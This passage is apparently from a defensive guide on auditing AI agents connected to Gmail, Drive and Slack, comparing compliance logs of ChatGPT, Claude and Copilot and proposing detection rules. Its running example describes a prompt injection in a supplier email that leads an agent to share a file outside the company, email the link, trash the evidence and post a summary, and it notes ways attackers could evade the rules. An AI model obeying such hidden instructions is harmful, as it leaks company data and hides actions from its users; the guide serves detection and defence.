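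Owners can also download a simpler audit log as a CSV file. It covers only the past 180 days and leaves out chat content, and its listed events don't include connector calls. An administrator could learn from this file alone that Dana started a conversation, but not that Claude shared a file.

### What ChatGPT and Copilot provide

OpenAI moved its export for ChatGPT Enterprise to a new Compliance Logs Platform in December 2025. The platform provides log files that each cover a period of time and don't change afterwards, and OpenAI promises a delay of minutes. *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, a guide from the data-copying company Fivetran, lists separate logs for conversation messages, apps and custom agents.

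Enkrypt AI, a security company that processes these logs, says they cover queries to connected apps and the results that ChatGPT receives. This description fits read actions better than write actions, so a company should have ChatGPT create a test item in a connected app and check whether the log contains the full arguments and the user's confirmation.

Microsoft keeps Copilot's records in Purview, its compliance product. The audit log records each interaction and the files Copilot used, but the text of the prompt and answer is stored in the user's mailbox. An investigator needs both to get something close to a trace. A company should test whether the log entry for a connector call includes the call's arguments.

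The type of Copilot connector also affects matching. Some connectors store outside content in Microsoft 365. Microsoft's *Nine new connectors now generally available* (2025) includes one for Google Drive. If Copilot answers from that stored content, Drive's log won't have a read at the time of Dana's question. Federated connectors use MCP and the user's own credentials to read from the outside service in real time, so those reads should appear in the service's log.

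Microsoft began rolling out Autopilot, an agent that can work without waiting for a prompt, to early-access customers on 17 November 2026. The agent has its own identity, and its sign-ins and actions appear under its own name, according to Microsoft's announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *Microsoft Copilot Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A search for the employee it works for could therefore miss them.

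| | ChatGPT | Claude | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main export | Compliance Logs Platform | Compliance API | Purview |
| Prompts and answers | In the conversation log | In chats and transcripts | Separate from the audit entry |
| Connector arguments | Queries; test for writes | Yes, with a size limit | Test |
| Approval of one call | Test | No field in the chat or session format | Test |

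### Approval records

A useful approval record shows who approved the call, when, and what they saw. If Dana saw only "Share a file?", her click is weak evidence that she agreed to share it with the outside address. The record should also show how long the approval lasts and which later calls it covers.

Claude's chat and session exports have no field showing whether a user or a setting decided on a tool call. Claude Code's separate telemetry can help, because its `tool_decision` event records the source of each decision. The value `user_temporary` means the user approved for now, `user_permanent` means the user saved the choice, and `config` means a setting decided.

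Approving a connector is a separate decision from approving an action taken through it. Anthropic's *Consultar actividades de cumplimiento* lists an event for when an administrator approves or dismisses members' requests to enable an MCP connector. That event can show why Dana had a Drive connector, but it isn't evidence that anyone agreed to share the price list.

Approval matters more for Copilot now that its connectors can reportedly change data. Microsoft had described federated connectors as a way to read information, but its release notes of 1 December 2026 reportedly list new actions that create, update and delete items in outside services. Copilot reportedly asks before each action by default and offers an "Always allow" option.

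Under the default setting, each write should come moments after a user's decision, so a complete trace would have one approval for each call. After the user chooses "Always allow", later writes would have no new approval, and the original may be weeks old or past its retention period. If the user refuses a call, the trace may still contain the proposed call, but the outside service should have no event for it.

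The outside service's log would probably look the same under the default setting and "Always allow", because the service receives the same request. An administrator can find out what Copilot's own log records by making one test edit under each setting and comparing the entries. Until then, a missing approval in the log shouldn't count as proof that Copilot acted without permission.

### OpenTelemetry

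Each platform names these fields differently, which makes it hard to search several traces together. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, addresses this with conventions for AI agents. It records each operation as a span, with a start time, an end time and named attributes. Spans from the same task share a trace ID.

A span for the Drive share might contain:

```
name:      execute_tool share_file
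trace_id:  TRACE_ID
start:     2026-12-08T09:14:26Z
end:       2026-12-08T09:14:28Z

gen_ai.operation.name:  execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name:       share_file
gen_ai.tool.call.id:    call_07
gen_ai.tool.call.arguments:
  { "file_id": "PRICE_LIST_ID",
    "email": "files@outside.example" }
```

The tool call's arguments are optional because they can contain private data, and the attribute for the tool's result is also optional. A platform can therefore follow the conventions without recording the file ID.

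The conventions still had "Development" status in early 2026, so attribute names could change. A company that builds searches on them should note which version its platform uses and repeat a test call after each upgrade.

According to Anthropic's comparison, the OpenTelemetry export for Cowork and Claude Code includes only shortened summaries of tool inputs. For tool results, it usually includes details such as size and success, although Claude Code can also capture the content. Anthropic recommends the Compliance API for content, but the API's transcripts lack device details that the telemetry has, so a company may want both.

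An agent can pass its trace ID to the MCP server with the call. Matching would be trivial if Gmail, Drive and Slack then wrote that ID to their audit logs, but Google and Slack don't document a field for it.

### What the times in a trace mean

A timestamp in a trace may not be the moment when the agent acted. Claude's exports use at least four meanings:

| Record | What the time means | Where to look for the action |
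|---|---|---|
| Claude's message in a chat | When Claude completed the last part of the message | Before this time |
| Message in a session on the user's machine | When the related request to the model took place | Between this time and the next request |
| Message in a cloud session | When the system saved the message | Close to this time, with some margin |
| Event in the CSV audit log | When the system wrote the log entry | At or before this time |

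In Anthropic's sample session from a user's machine, Claude asks to read a file at 14:02:11, and the result arrives with the next request at 14:02:38. The read could have happened at any point in those 27 seconds, so a search within five seconds of the call might miss it.

Cloud messages can share a timestamp or appear slightly out of order, so Anthropic tells developers to keep them in the order the export returns them. Sorting them by time could put a tool call before the email that prompted it.

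### A matching procedure

1. Convert all times to UTC. Dana's trace has 10:14:26 with an offset of one hour, which becomes 09:14:26. Slack's Unix times need converting too.
2. Give each person and agent one internal name. Dana has an email address at Google, a member ID in Slack and perhaps a user ID on the agent platform. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* recommends its user ID over the email address, because the ID stays the same when the address changes.
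3. Translate tool names into log events. A call to `share_file` corresponds to `change_user_access` in Drive. One call can match several events, as when an agent shares a file with several people at once.
4. Look for a shared request or object ID. If the only shared ID belongs to an object, such as a file, check the action, target and time too, because the agent may have shared the same file twice.
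5. If there is no shared ID, compare the client ID, user, action, target and time.
6. If several candidates remain, keep them all and mark the match as ambiguous. The nearest time isn't always the right one.
7. Wait for late records, then classify each event as matched, service-only or trace-only.

A company can choose the time window in step 5 by testing. Suppose each service event happens up to six seconds after the agent's call, and the two systems' clocks differ by up to two seconds. The search should then run from two seconds before each call to eight seconds after it.

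### Five events from 8 December

Dana's company collects the logs at 09:20 and again at 11:00. The trace times below are in UTC, and the last row adds a later Drive event that is not part of Dana's request:

| Trace | Service log | What connects them | Class at 11:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:26, share the price list | Drive, 09:14:27, `change_user_access` | File ID and outside address | Matched |
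| 09:14:30, email the link | Gmail, 09:14:31, number 1 | Client ID, user, recipient and time | Matched |
| 09:14:35, move a message to Trash | Gmail, 09:14:36, number 13 | Message ID | Matched |
| 09:14:40, post the summary | Slack, 09:14:41, `mcp_slack_send_message_tool_called` | Application ID, user, channel and time | Matched |
| None | Drive, 09:52:10, `access_item_content` | Nothing | Service-only |

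The share is easiest to match because the file ID is in both the tool call and Drive's log. The outgoing email needs the fallback in step 5 because Gmail's API gives the agent one ID for the new message, while the audit log uses the ID from the message's header. The subject, if the trace contains it, would strengthen the match.

The message in Trash has the same two kinds of ID. The agent had read that message earlier, so the trace may contain both IDs in the result of that read. If the connector passed on only the API's ID, the investigator would have to match the records by account, action and time instead.

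The Slack post was trace-only at 09:20 because Slack's record had not yet reached the company, but the record had arrived by 11:00. If the connector had used Slack's ordinary API, the post would probably have stayed trace-only, since Slack lists no audit event for posts made that way.

The read at 09:52 has Dana's name and her agent's client ID, but it happened more than half an hour after the job ended. Nothing in the trace explains it, so someone needs to find out which program or person made the request.

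All four of the agent's actions match, but Dana asked for only one. Matching connects an event to a job, and the investigator still has to compare the job with Dana's request.

### Late records

If a record keeps the time of the action, a delay in its arrival means the company has to wait longer before calling an event unmatched, but it doesn't need a wider matching window. The timestamps in Claude's CSV file instead show when the system wrote each entry, so the matching window also has to allow for any delay in writing.

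Events normally appear in Claude's activity feed within a minute, according to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*, but session transcripts can take several minutes. A comparison has to wait for the slowest source. A company can estimate the delay by performing test actions at different times of day and recording when each one appears. If the slowest takes 40 minutes, an hour would be a reasonable wait.

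The collection schedule can also create false gaps. Suppose a program runs at 10:01, collects the records from 09:00 to 10:00, and then moves on to the next hour. A record from 09:59 that appears at 10:03 will be in neither batch. Anthropic recommends overlapping the collection periods by a few minutes, or searching older periods again, and removing duplicates by event ID.

### Several agents with one client ID

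Suppose Dana also has a reordering agent in the same application. Her summary agent reads the price list at 09:14:20, and the reordering agent reads it at 09:14:23. Drive logs two reads, at 09:14:24 and 09:14:25, with the same user, file and client ID. Each logged read falls within the ten-second window for both calls, so the investigator can't tell which agent caused which read.

The totals still help, since two calls and two reads suggest that the trace accounts for all the activity. If Drive had logged a third read at 09:14:26, one of the three would have no matching call, but the investigator couldn't tell which.

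Busy applications make this worse. One that reads 1,800 files an hour for Dana makes a request every two seconds on average, so a ten-second window contains about five reads. Matching on the file ID as well usually leaves far fewer candidates. A narrower window would also reduce them, but it might exclude the right event.

If the developer registered a separate client ID for each agent, that would remove much of the ambiguity, but two simultaneous sessions of the same agent would still share an ID.

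### What unmatched events can mean

| Class | Possible reason | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Service-only | The platform doesn't export that session | Which product and sign-in method the user had |
| Service-only | A user deleted the chat, or its retention period ended | The deletion date and the company's retention settings |
| Service-only | Another feature of the application made the request | The application's buttons and background jobs |
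| Service-only | Someone else has the token | The address and other activity under the client ID |
| Trace-only | The service refused the request | The error in the tool result |
| Trace-only | The service doesn't log that action | A test of the same action |
| Trace-only | Another organisation has the record | Who owns the file |
| Trace-only | The platform answered from stored content | Whether the connector keeps an index |

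For both classes, a record may simply be late.

A service-only share or deletion usually deserves attention first, because something has changed and there is no trace to explain it. But service-only events will be common at a company where half the engineers use Claude Code through Bedrock. Such a company should find out how many its normal work produces before treating them as suspicious.

Trace-only events can matter too. If an agent tries to share the same file with five outside addresses and Drive blocks each attempt, nothing has left the company, but the attempts may be a sign of an attack.

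### How long the records last

A company can match events only as far back as its shortest-lived record goes. Fivetran can fetch only the last 30 days of several ChatGPT logs, so a company that wants to keep records for longer has to copy them regularly. Entries in Claude's activity feed are kept for six years, as are transcripts of sessions on users' machines unless the company sets another period. Some organisations that handle health data can keep those transcripts for only 30 days.

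Retention periods don't always start at the same point. For Claude chats, Anthropic counts from the latest activity, so a new message restarts the period for the whole chat. For a session on a user's machine, each request to the model expires separately. If a company keeps records for 30 days and a session runs for six weeks, the original request may expire while the later tool calls remain.

Anthropic records activity events and transcripts from users' machines only while the Compliance API is on. A company should enable it before giving employees access, or these records will be missing for any earlier use.

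### The privacy cost of a full trace

A trace detailed enough to explain the attack on Dana contains her unread emails from suppliers, including names, prices and perhaps bank details. The senders probably don't know that their messages are in it. Anthropic doesn't mask passwords or personal data in transcripts from users' machines, so someone with access to those transcripts may be able to read mail that Gmail's permissions would have kept private.

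A company can limit who holds the export keys. It can also monitor their use, because Anthropic records each request to the Compliance API as an activity. The monitoring program needs only read permission. Anyone holding a key with the separate deletion permission could permanently erase chats that an investigation depends on.

As a compromise, the company could keep times, user IDs, tool names and object IDs for a year, but the full prompts and email text for only 90 days. It could also keep a hash of the arguments, although someone can often recover a short value such as an email address by hashing likely guesses. If Dana's company discovered the attack after four months, it could still match the share to her agent's job, but the trace would no longer include the supplier's message. The company can reduce that risk by copying the full trace to a restricted store as soon as an alert fires.

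## Which actions warrant an alert

Dana's agent took four sensitive actions in about 14 seconds, and a company with a few hundred such agents could log tens of thousands a day. The company can record them all, but its staff have time to look at only a few. Whether an action triggers an alert should therefore depend on how much harm it could do and whether anything about the circumstances looks wrong.

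### Five questions about harm

Whether an action warrants an alert depends partly on whether someone can undo it. A user can take a message out of Trash but can't recall a sent email. Sharing a file with an outsider can only be partly undone, because the user can withdraw access but can't delete any copies the outsider has made.

Whether a sharing action warrants an alert depends partly on who gains access. Giving access to a colleague is usually less concerning than giving it to a named outsider, which is usually less concerning than giving it to anyone who has the link.

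The logs don't contain the text of files or emails, so it is hard to tell from them how sensitive an object is. If a company puts classification labels on its files, Google can include them in Drive's log, and a rule can look for "Confidential". Slack logs an event called `native_dlp_rule_action_applied` when one of its data loss prevention rules triggers. Without labels, a rule can use little except the title, and a file called "Price list" could be a public catalogue or a supplier's confidential terms.

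Whether an action warrants an alert depends partly on how many objects it affects. The number of log events can understate this, because an agent that shares one folder also gives access to everything in it.

Does it widen later access? If it does, the harm can continue after the agent has finished.

These are the answers for Dana's case:

| Action | Can she undo it? | Who gains access? | How sensitive? | How many objects? | Later access? |
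|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the price list | Access yes, copies no | One outsider | Depends on the contents | One file | To later versions of the file |
| Email the link | No | The same outsider | Low without the share | One message | No |
| Move the message to Trash | Yes, for a time | Nobody | It contains the evidence | One message | No |
| Post the summary | Partly, since colleagues may have read it | Members of the channel | Some supplier details | One message | No |

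It is better to start from the worst answer and then consider how often the action is part of normal work. Averaging the scores for each answer can understate a serious risk. A forwarding rule, for example, is easy to remove, changes one setting and exposes nothing at the moment the agent creates it, so its average would be low, even though it could send out a director's mail for months.

### Sorting the actions

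The table below applies this approach to 16 actions, assuming an agent took each one. "Immediate" means someone should look at the action straight away. "In context" means the action deserves an alert only if something else about it is unusual. The rest are logged in case an investigator needs them.

| Action by an agent | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail: forwards all new mail to an outside address | Immediate | Mail keeps leaving after the task ends |
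| Gmail: adds a delegate to a mailbox | Immediate | Another person can now use the mailbox |
| Drive: opens a confidential file to anyone with the link | Immediate | The company may never learn who read it |
| Drive: adds an outsider to a shared drive | Immediate | The outsider gets the current files and later ones |
| Slack: makes a private channel public | Immediate | Colleagues can read years of private messages |
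| Slack: gains broader scopes for its application | Immediate | The agent can do more from now on |
| Gmail: sends an email to an outside address | In context | Nobody can recall it, but it is often normal work |
| Gmail: permanently deletes a message | In context | The user can't restore it from Trash |
| Drive: shares a file with a named outsider | In context | The recipient may be a customer or a stranger |
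| Drive: deletes a file without using Trash | In context | The file may be temporary or the only copy |
| Slack: creates a public link to a file | In context | Anyone can use the link, but the file may be harmless |
| Slack: posts in a channel with outside members | In context | Outsiders can read it, as the user may have intended |
| Gmail: moves one message to Trash | Record only | The user can restore it |
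| Drive: shares one file with a colleague | Record only | The file stays inside the company |
| Drive: edits one file | Record only | An earlier version may still exist |
| Slack: posts in an internal channel | Record only | Many agents do this all day |

A company should adjust the table to its own work. A law firm that never shares client files through Drive could move sharing files outside the firm into the first group, but an advertising agency that did the same would get more alerts than it could review.

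Two of the actions the attacker wanted are in the middle group and one is in the last. No single entry in Dana's case would warrant an immediate alert, so the company has to rely on context to notice the attack.

### What raises or lowers severity

A share or an email is more suspicious if the company has never dealt with the recipient. The check should cover the whole company's history, because an address that is new to one employee may belong to a customer her colleagues write to every week. It should also go back far enough to include infrequent contacts. Elastic publishes a detection rule for its security software that flags the first sign-in from an unfamiliar network. The rule uses 14 days of history, and Elastic labels it as noisy. With so short a history, a supplier who writes once a quarter would look new every time. A familiar recipient is only mildly reassuring, since an attacker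 may have hijacked the recipient's account.

A new application also warrants an alert. Elastic's *First Time Seen Google Workspace OAuth Login from Third-Party Application* fires the first time a client ID appears in the organisation's OAuth log with a sign-in scope. Elastic rates the rule medium and warns of false positives from test applications and from vendors that change their client ID during an upgrade. Because the rule requires a scope that identifies the user, it would miss an application that asked only for permission to send mail.

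Whether a volume is unusual depends on what that agent normally does. An agent that files invoices might move 2,000 files on the last day of every month, while 40 would be strange for Dana's summary agent. Backup products such as Afi can also cause false alarms. A new agent has no history to compare against, so the company needs a fixed limit for its first few weeks.

An approval lowers severity if the record shows that the user saw the recipient and the file before agreeing. An "Always allow" chosen a month ago counts for much less. A new forwarding rule or shared-drive member should trigger an alert even if the user approved it, because a careless click could do serious harm and asking the user takes a minute.

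A sequence of actions can be suspicious even when each step is ordinary. Elastic's *Google Workspace Object Copied from External Drive with App Consent* describes a rule that detects when a user copies a document from an outside Drive and, within minutes, authorizes an application that requests access to Google's scripting service. The rule also requires both events to come from the same IP address. For agents, the client ID is a better way to link events than the IP address, because one vendor's servers may act for many people.

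### Rule 1: an outside share soon after outside mail

The first rule looks for the sequence in Dana's case:

```
AGENTS     = client IDs of approved agents
KNOWN      = outside addresses the company already deals with
WINDOW     = 10 minutes

for each Drive event D:
  if D.client_id is in AGENTS
  and D gives new access to an outsider or to anyone with the link:

    R = an email read where
          R.user = D.user
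          and R.client_id = D.client_id
          and R.sender is outside the company
          and R.time is at most WINDOW before D.time

    if R exists and D.target is not in KNOWN:
      alert with D.user, D.file_id, D.target, R.message_id
```

If the agent opens a link to anyone, there is no target, so the last condition is true and the rule fires.

The rule's weak point is detecting the email read, because Gmail's event number 33 may not cover the company's agent. If it doesn't, the rule has to take the reads from the agent trace. If the trace also has a session ID, "in the same session" is a better condition than "within ten minutes" because it doesn't depend on the agent's speed.

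Some rules trigger an alert when an agent shares a file with a stranger within ten minutes of reading outside email. These rules are more informative for an agent that mostly works on internal files and seldom opens outside mail. An agent that reads supplier email all day has nearly always read some in the past ten minutes, so it would trigger an alert for almost every share with a stranger.

Delay can also defeat the rule. If the hidden instruction told the agent to put the share on tomorrow's task list, the read and the share would be a day apart.

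### Rule 2: bulk deletion by one client ID

The second rule counts files across every user of the same agent:

```
every 5 minutes, for each client ID C in AGENTS:

  events = Drive events from the last 60 minutes where
             client_id = C
             and ( event = "trash"
                   or ( event = "delete"
                        and deletion_reason is
                            "individual_delete" or "empty_trash" ) )

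  files = distinct file IDs in events
  limit = the larger of 10 and 3 × BUSIEST_NORMAL_HOUR[C]

  if count(files) > limit:
    alert with C, the users, the files
```

The rule counts distinct files so that a file moved to Trash and then permanently deleted counts only once. It excludes Drive's automatic deletions because the agent moved those files to Trash weeks earlier.

RuleHound's *GSuite Drive Many Documents Deleted* describes a similar rule from Panther, a security company, that fires when one user moves more than 10 distinct documents to Trash within an hour. Counting by user would miss an attacker who emails the same hidden instruction to 40 employees and has each of their agents delete three files. No user would exceed 10 deletions, but the client ID their agents share would have 120.

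A popular agent has the reverse problem. If 500 people use it, its busiest normal hour may include 200 deletions, and the limit would be 600. An attack that deleted 50 of Dana's files would stay well below that. The company should therefore run both versions, one counting by client ID and the other by client ID and user together.

The same rule works for Gmail if it counts message IDs with event numbers 13 and 27. In Slack, it can count `file_deleted` events after filtering them by application ID.

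### Rule 3: new forwarding or broader access

The third rule needs no sequence or count, because one event can be enough:

```
for each new event E:

  if E.event = "email_forwarding_out_of_domain"
  and the forwarding is not on the approved list:
    alert

  if E is a change to a Gmail setting in the admin log
  and E.setting_name is "UNIFIED_MAIL_ROUTING",
      "MESSAGE_SECURITY_RULE", "ALIAS_TABLE" or "EMAIL_ROUTE"
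  and there is no matching change request:
    alert

  if E.event = "authorize" in Google's OAuth log:
    extra = E.scopes minus APPROVED_SCOPES[E.client_id]
    if extra includes sending, sharing, deleting or settings:
      alert

  if E.event = "AUTHORIZE_API_CLIENT_ACCESS"
  or E.event = "app_scopes_expanded" in Slack:
    alert unless there is a matching change request
```

The first condition uses the login-service event from Kluter's rule. The second follows Elastic, which rates administrators' routing changes as high severity, with a risk score of 73. Elastic's *Google Workspace API Access Granted via Domain-Wide Delegation* gives a new delegation grant the same score, compared with 47 for a new application.

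The scope comparison covers a case that a first-seen rule misses. If Dana's company approved her agent to read mail in January, and in June the agent requests permission to send it, the first-seen rule won't trigger an alert because the client ID is already known. Only a list of the scopes the company approved for each client ID would reveal the change.

An unknown application has no approved scopes, so this rule would also fire for it. Companies often change how they route mail when they migrate or archive it, so the team making those changes should file its request before starting.

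### Fields the rules need

| Rule | Log | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gmail log or agent trace | User, client ID, sender, message ID, time |
| 1 | Drive | Event name, user, client ID, file ID, target, old and new values, visibility, time |
| 2 | Drive | Event name, deletion reason, user, client ID, file ID, time |
| 3 | Google login service | Event name, user and, if available, the forwarding address |
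| 3 | Google admin log | Event name, administrator, setting name, client ID |
| 3 | Google OAuth log | Event name, user, client ID, scopes |
| 3 | Slack | Action, application ID, scopes |

Late records affect Rule 1 most because it compares two logs. Elastic notes that Google's admin and audit events can take from minutes to three days to appear. Its routing rule therefore runs every 10 minutes and searches by the time a record arrived, so late records still get checked. Rule 1 should do the same, but it has to use the time of each action to decide which came first. If the Gmail record arrives an hour after the Drive record, the program has to check the share again.

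### Google's activity rules

An organisation can build simple versions of these alerts as activity rules in Google's admin console. Activity rules can notify administrators of an event and also respond to it, for example by suspending a user. Google used to have separate reporting rules that only notified administrators, but *Reporting rules are now activity rules* (2025) announced that Google was merging the two, so administrators now create only activity rules.

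The differences between editions of Workspace remain. Business editions can send notifications but can't set thresholds, such as "more than 10 times in an hour", or take automatic actions. Google's *Admin access to reporting rules & activity rules* also lists which logs each edition can use:

| Edition | Logs available for rules | Thresholds and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise Plus, Education Plus, Frontline Plus | All event logs the administrator may view | Yes |
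| Enterprise Standard, Cloud Identity Premium | OAuth, user, device, Chrome, voice and rules logs | Yes |
| Business Starter, Standard and Plus | All event logs the administrator may view | No |

According to this list, a company on Business Standard can create a rule for Drive or Gmail events, but one on Enterprise Standard can't. This is odd, so it is worth checking in the console before buying an edition for its alerts.

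Google's help page for the Drive log marks eight fields that administrators couldn't use in reporting rules: Domain, Encrypted, IP address, Recipients, Old value, New value, Old value IDs and New value IDs. The page still uses the old name, "reporting rules", and the announcement of the merger doesn't mention these fields. An administrator can check whether the restriction still applies by trying to add one of them to a new rule.

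The missing old and new values would matter most. When Dana's company withdraws one outsider's access to a file that other outsiders can still open, Drive logs a change of user access and a visibility of "shared externally". Without those values, a rule can't distinguish this from a new share, so it could trigger an alert when someone removes access. App ID, Target and Visibility are not among the marked fields, so a rule can still use them to look for external shares by a particular agent.

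Google's *Create and manage activity rules* describes several other limits:

- On the lower editions, a rule can have up to five conditions, all of which must be true. Without an "or", a company with 12 agents needs 12 rules.
- A threshold counts events for all users together. If a rule suspends users after five failed sign-ins in an hour, five people who each mistype a password once could all lose access.
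- When a rule has a one-hour threshold, later events in that hour join the first alert without a new email. A harmless share at 09:05 could therefore hide the one by Dana's agent at 09:14.
- Rules for Drive events can't take automatic actions, so they can't remove an outsider's access.
- A rule runs after the event and can't prevent it.

Each rule also searches only one data source, so it can't detect the sequence in Rule 1. Rule 2 is partly possible on the higher editions, because an administrator can combine an App ID with a fixed threshold, but that threshold can't adjust to the agent's normal activity. Rule 3 suits these tools best. An administrator could create separate rules for the admin and OAuth logs, though each agent's approved scopes would need their own conditions.

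### Whether published rules distinguish agents

Security companies publish detection rules that customers can copy, but few fit Dana's case. On 1 December 2026, Elastic's set for Google Workspace had 27 rules, mostly for sign-ins, devices and administrators' settings. None of their descriptions mentions AI agents, ordinary file sharing with outsiders, or a user deleting many Drive files.

Google Cloud has published more than 20 rules for its Chronicle security software, and some come closer. One detects files shared with free email domains, another detects multiple deletions, and a third detects a suspicious login followed by a file share. An attacker who had registered `outside.example` would avoid the first rule. The third wouldn't catch a prompt injection, because Dana's login was normal.

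A related rule, which looks for a download after a suspicious login, has another gap. Its code connects the two events by user ID and searches only for Drive's `download` event, so it could miss files that an agent reads through the API.

Some alert rules deliberately ignore requests from applications. In 2024, Datadog's *Large amount of downloads on Google Drive* described one that did so to reduce false alarms. That made sense when most such requests came from backup and indexing programs, but it would also exclude every AI agent. Datadog still published a rule by that name in April 2026, and a company that uses it should check whether the exclusion remains.

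Splunk's *Gsuite Drive Share In External Email* detects files shared outside the organization by comparing the email domains of the sharer and the recipient. Splunk marks it as experimental and hasn't fully tested it.

None of these descriptions mentions a way to separate AI agents from other software. Elastic's rule for new applications uses the client ID, but it treats an agent and a calendar program alike. A company can limit any of the rules to agents by checking the client ID against a list of the agents it uses. Rules for Slack's `mcp_slack_` events don't need such a list.

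### Why most alerts will be false

Even a good rule produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 50,000 sensitive actions a day and attackers cause five of them. A rule detects 90% of the attacker-driven actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

```
true alerts  = 5 × 0.90             = 4.5
false alerts = 49,995 × 0.01        ≈ 500
precision    = 4.5 / (4.5 + 500)    ≈ 0.9%
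```

Precision, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, is less than one in 100 here. The false-alarm rate is small, but harmless actions outnumber real problems by about 10,000 to one, so most alerts are false. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the company needs more than ten full-time investigators to do about 84 hours of work a day.

A rule that detected every attack would hardly help, because only five of its 505 alerts, or about 1%, would be true. To make half the alerts true, the company would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.009%.

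The calculation counts only attacks as real problems. Some of the 500 alerts may reveal agent errors, such as a file sent to the wrong person named Ariel, and the company would want to know about those too. But with precision this low, it would be reckless to have a rule suspend users automatically.

Filtering by severity first can reduce the number of actions the rule is applied to. Suppose 2,000 of the 50,000 actions are serious enough for an alert, including four of the five driven by an attacker. The same rule would then produce 3.6 true alerts and about 20 false ones, a precision of about 15%. The fifth attacker action might be a minor one, such as moving a message to Trash, that an investigator could find while looking into the other four.

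### Grouping by task and requiring two signals

Dana's agent took three unrequested actions in one job, so three separate alerts would describe the same attack. A company could instead judge each task as a whole. If the 50,000 actions belong to 10,000 tasks, and the five attacker-driven actions belong to two of those tasks, it would be looking for two tasks among 10,000. It could also require two different signals, such as a new recipient and an unusual volume, before sending an alert.

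If every signal detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, the daily results are:

| What the company judges | Signals required | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | One | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% |
| Each action | Two | 4.05 | 5 | 45% |
| Each task | One | 1.8 | 100 | 1.8% |
| Each task | Two | 1.62 | 1 | 62% |

Grouping reduces the work mainly because there are fewer tasks than actions, but only if the signal is applied to the whole task and has the same 1% error rate. If the company instead flags a task whenever any of its five actions sets off the old rule, a harmless task has five chances to cause a false alarm. About 4.9% of tasks would then do so, or 490 a day, and grouping would achieve almost nothing. It would help more if the false alarms came in clusters, for example because one odd but harmless task set off the rule five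 times.

Requiring a second signal makes the larger difference, but the company misses more attacks. If two signals each detect 90% of attacks, both will detect only 81%. With two attacked tasks a day, the company would miss one about every two and a half days, compared with one every five days with a single signal. One signal should therefore remain enough to trigger an alert for actions in the immediate group.

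Multiplying 1% by 1% to get 0.01% assumes that the signals are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. But real signals often have a common cause. When Dana's company takes on a new supplier, her agent will read mail from an unknown sender and may then share a file with an unknown recipient, so both signals can fire on legitimate work.

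Suppose the second signal fires on 20% of the harmless tasks that set off the first. The company would then get 20 false alerts a day instead of one, and precision would fall from 62% to about 7%. That is still better than with one signal, but far below the table's figure. Signals from different sources, such as the recipient's history and the user's approval record, are more likely to be independent than two signals that both reflect the same new supplier.

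A company can test how often two signals fire together on harmless tasks before it relies on the combination. Google's activity rules have a Monitor setting that lets administrators review what a rule would catch before they enforce it, and most security software can save matches without sending alerts. If each signal fires on 1% of harmless tasks and both fire together on 0.2%, they are not independent, because independent signals would fire together on only 0.01%. Missed attacks produce no alerts, so the company needs a different test for the detection rate. It could send its own agents emails with harmless hidden instructions and count how many of the resulting actions its rules catch.

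## How the causes differ in the logs

A stolen token, a malicious application, prompt injection and an agent error can all produce the same event in Drive's log. To tell them apart, Dana's company has to look at the records around the event, such as the address the request came from, the date of her consent and the text her agent had read. Several published incidents show roughly how much the company can learn from each.

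### Stolen tokens

The best-documented theft of connector tokens involved Drift, a website chatbot from the sales software company Salesloft. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's client alert, explains that intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025. Although Drift's customers had done nothing unusual, the intruders stole the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to the customers' other services, including Google Workspace and Salesforce, which many companies use to store customer records.

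*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the thefts, describes how the attackers used the tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025, then searched it for passwords and access keys. On 9 August they also used tokens from the Drift Email integration to read mail in "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only accounts that someone had connected to Drift. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that the wider campaign might have affected.

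The client ID can't be used to detect a stolen token. Google ties each token to an application when it issues the token, so requests made with a stolen copy carry the same client ID as genuine ones. A search for unfamiliar applications would have missed the attackers because the customers had approved Drift themselves. Any company that had excluded Drift's client ID from its alerts to reduce noise would also have filtered out the attackers' requests.

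Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that lost data in the attack, published a detailed timeline of what the attackers did in its Salesforce account:

| Time in August 2025 (UTC) | What the attackers did |
|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | Logged in with the stolen credential from an Amazon Web Services address and listed the types of data |
| 13th, 19:33 | Looked up the structure of support cases and ran a first broad query |
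| 14th, 00:17 | Counted the accounts, contacts and users |
| 14th, 11:09 | Checked how many API requests Salesforce allowed |
| 16th, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
| 17th, 11:11 | Logged in from a DigitalOcean address and began exporting the text of the cases |
| 17th, 11:15 | Finished the export and deleted the job that had produced it |

The request pattern is suspicious because Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company, and a chatbot used for that has little reason to count every user in the system or look up the API limits. The export took just over three minutes, so an hourly check for large transfers would have been too late to stop it. The counting began three days earlier, so detecting it would have given more warning.

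Network origin is useful if the company knows which addresses the vendor normally uses. Most of the addresses that Larsen and colleagues list belong to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A business connector would hardly ever use Tor, so a Tor address is a strong sign of theft. The Amazon address they list is much weaker evidence because many genuine connectors also run on Amazon's servers.

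The attackers' programs also sent unusual user agents, including `Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0`. Slack's audit log records the user agent, so a security team can look for unusual ones there too. But an attacker can set any user agent, so a normal one doesn't rule out theft.

For an AI agent, a missing trace is another sign of theft, because a thief can send requests to Google directly, bypassing the agent's platform. The unmatched read at 09:52 on 8 December could be such a request, or it could come from a harmless background job. If an intruder broke into the platform and started jobs there, the platform would write traces as usual, so the investigator would have to notice that Dana had not requested those jobs.

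These signs come mostly from Salesforce's records, since Google hasn't published log entries from the affected mailboxes. They were also easier to recognize after the attack. Cloudflare began responding on 23 August, 11 days after the first login, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. The deleted job had been the main evidence of the export, but Cloudflare could still reconstruct the attack from the remaining logs.

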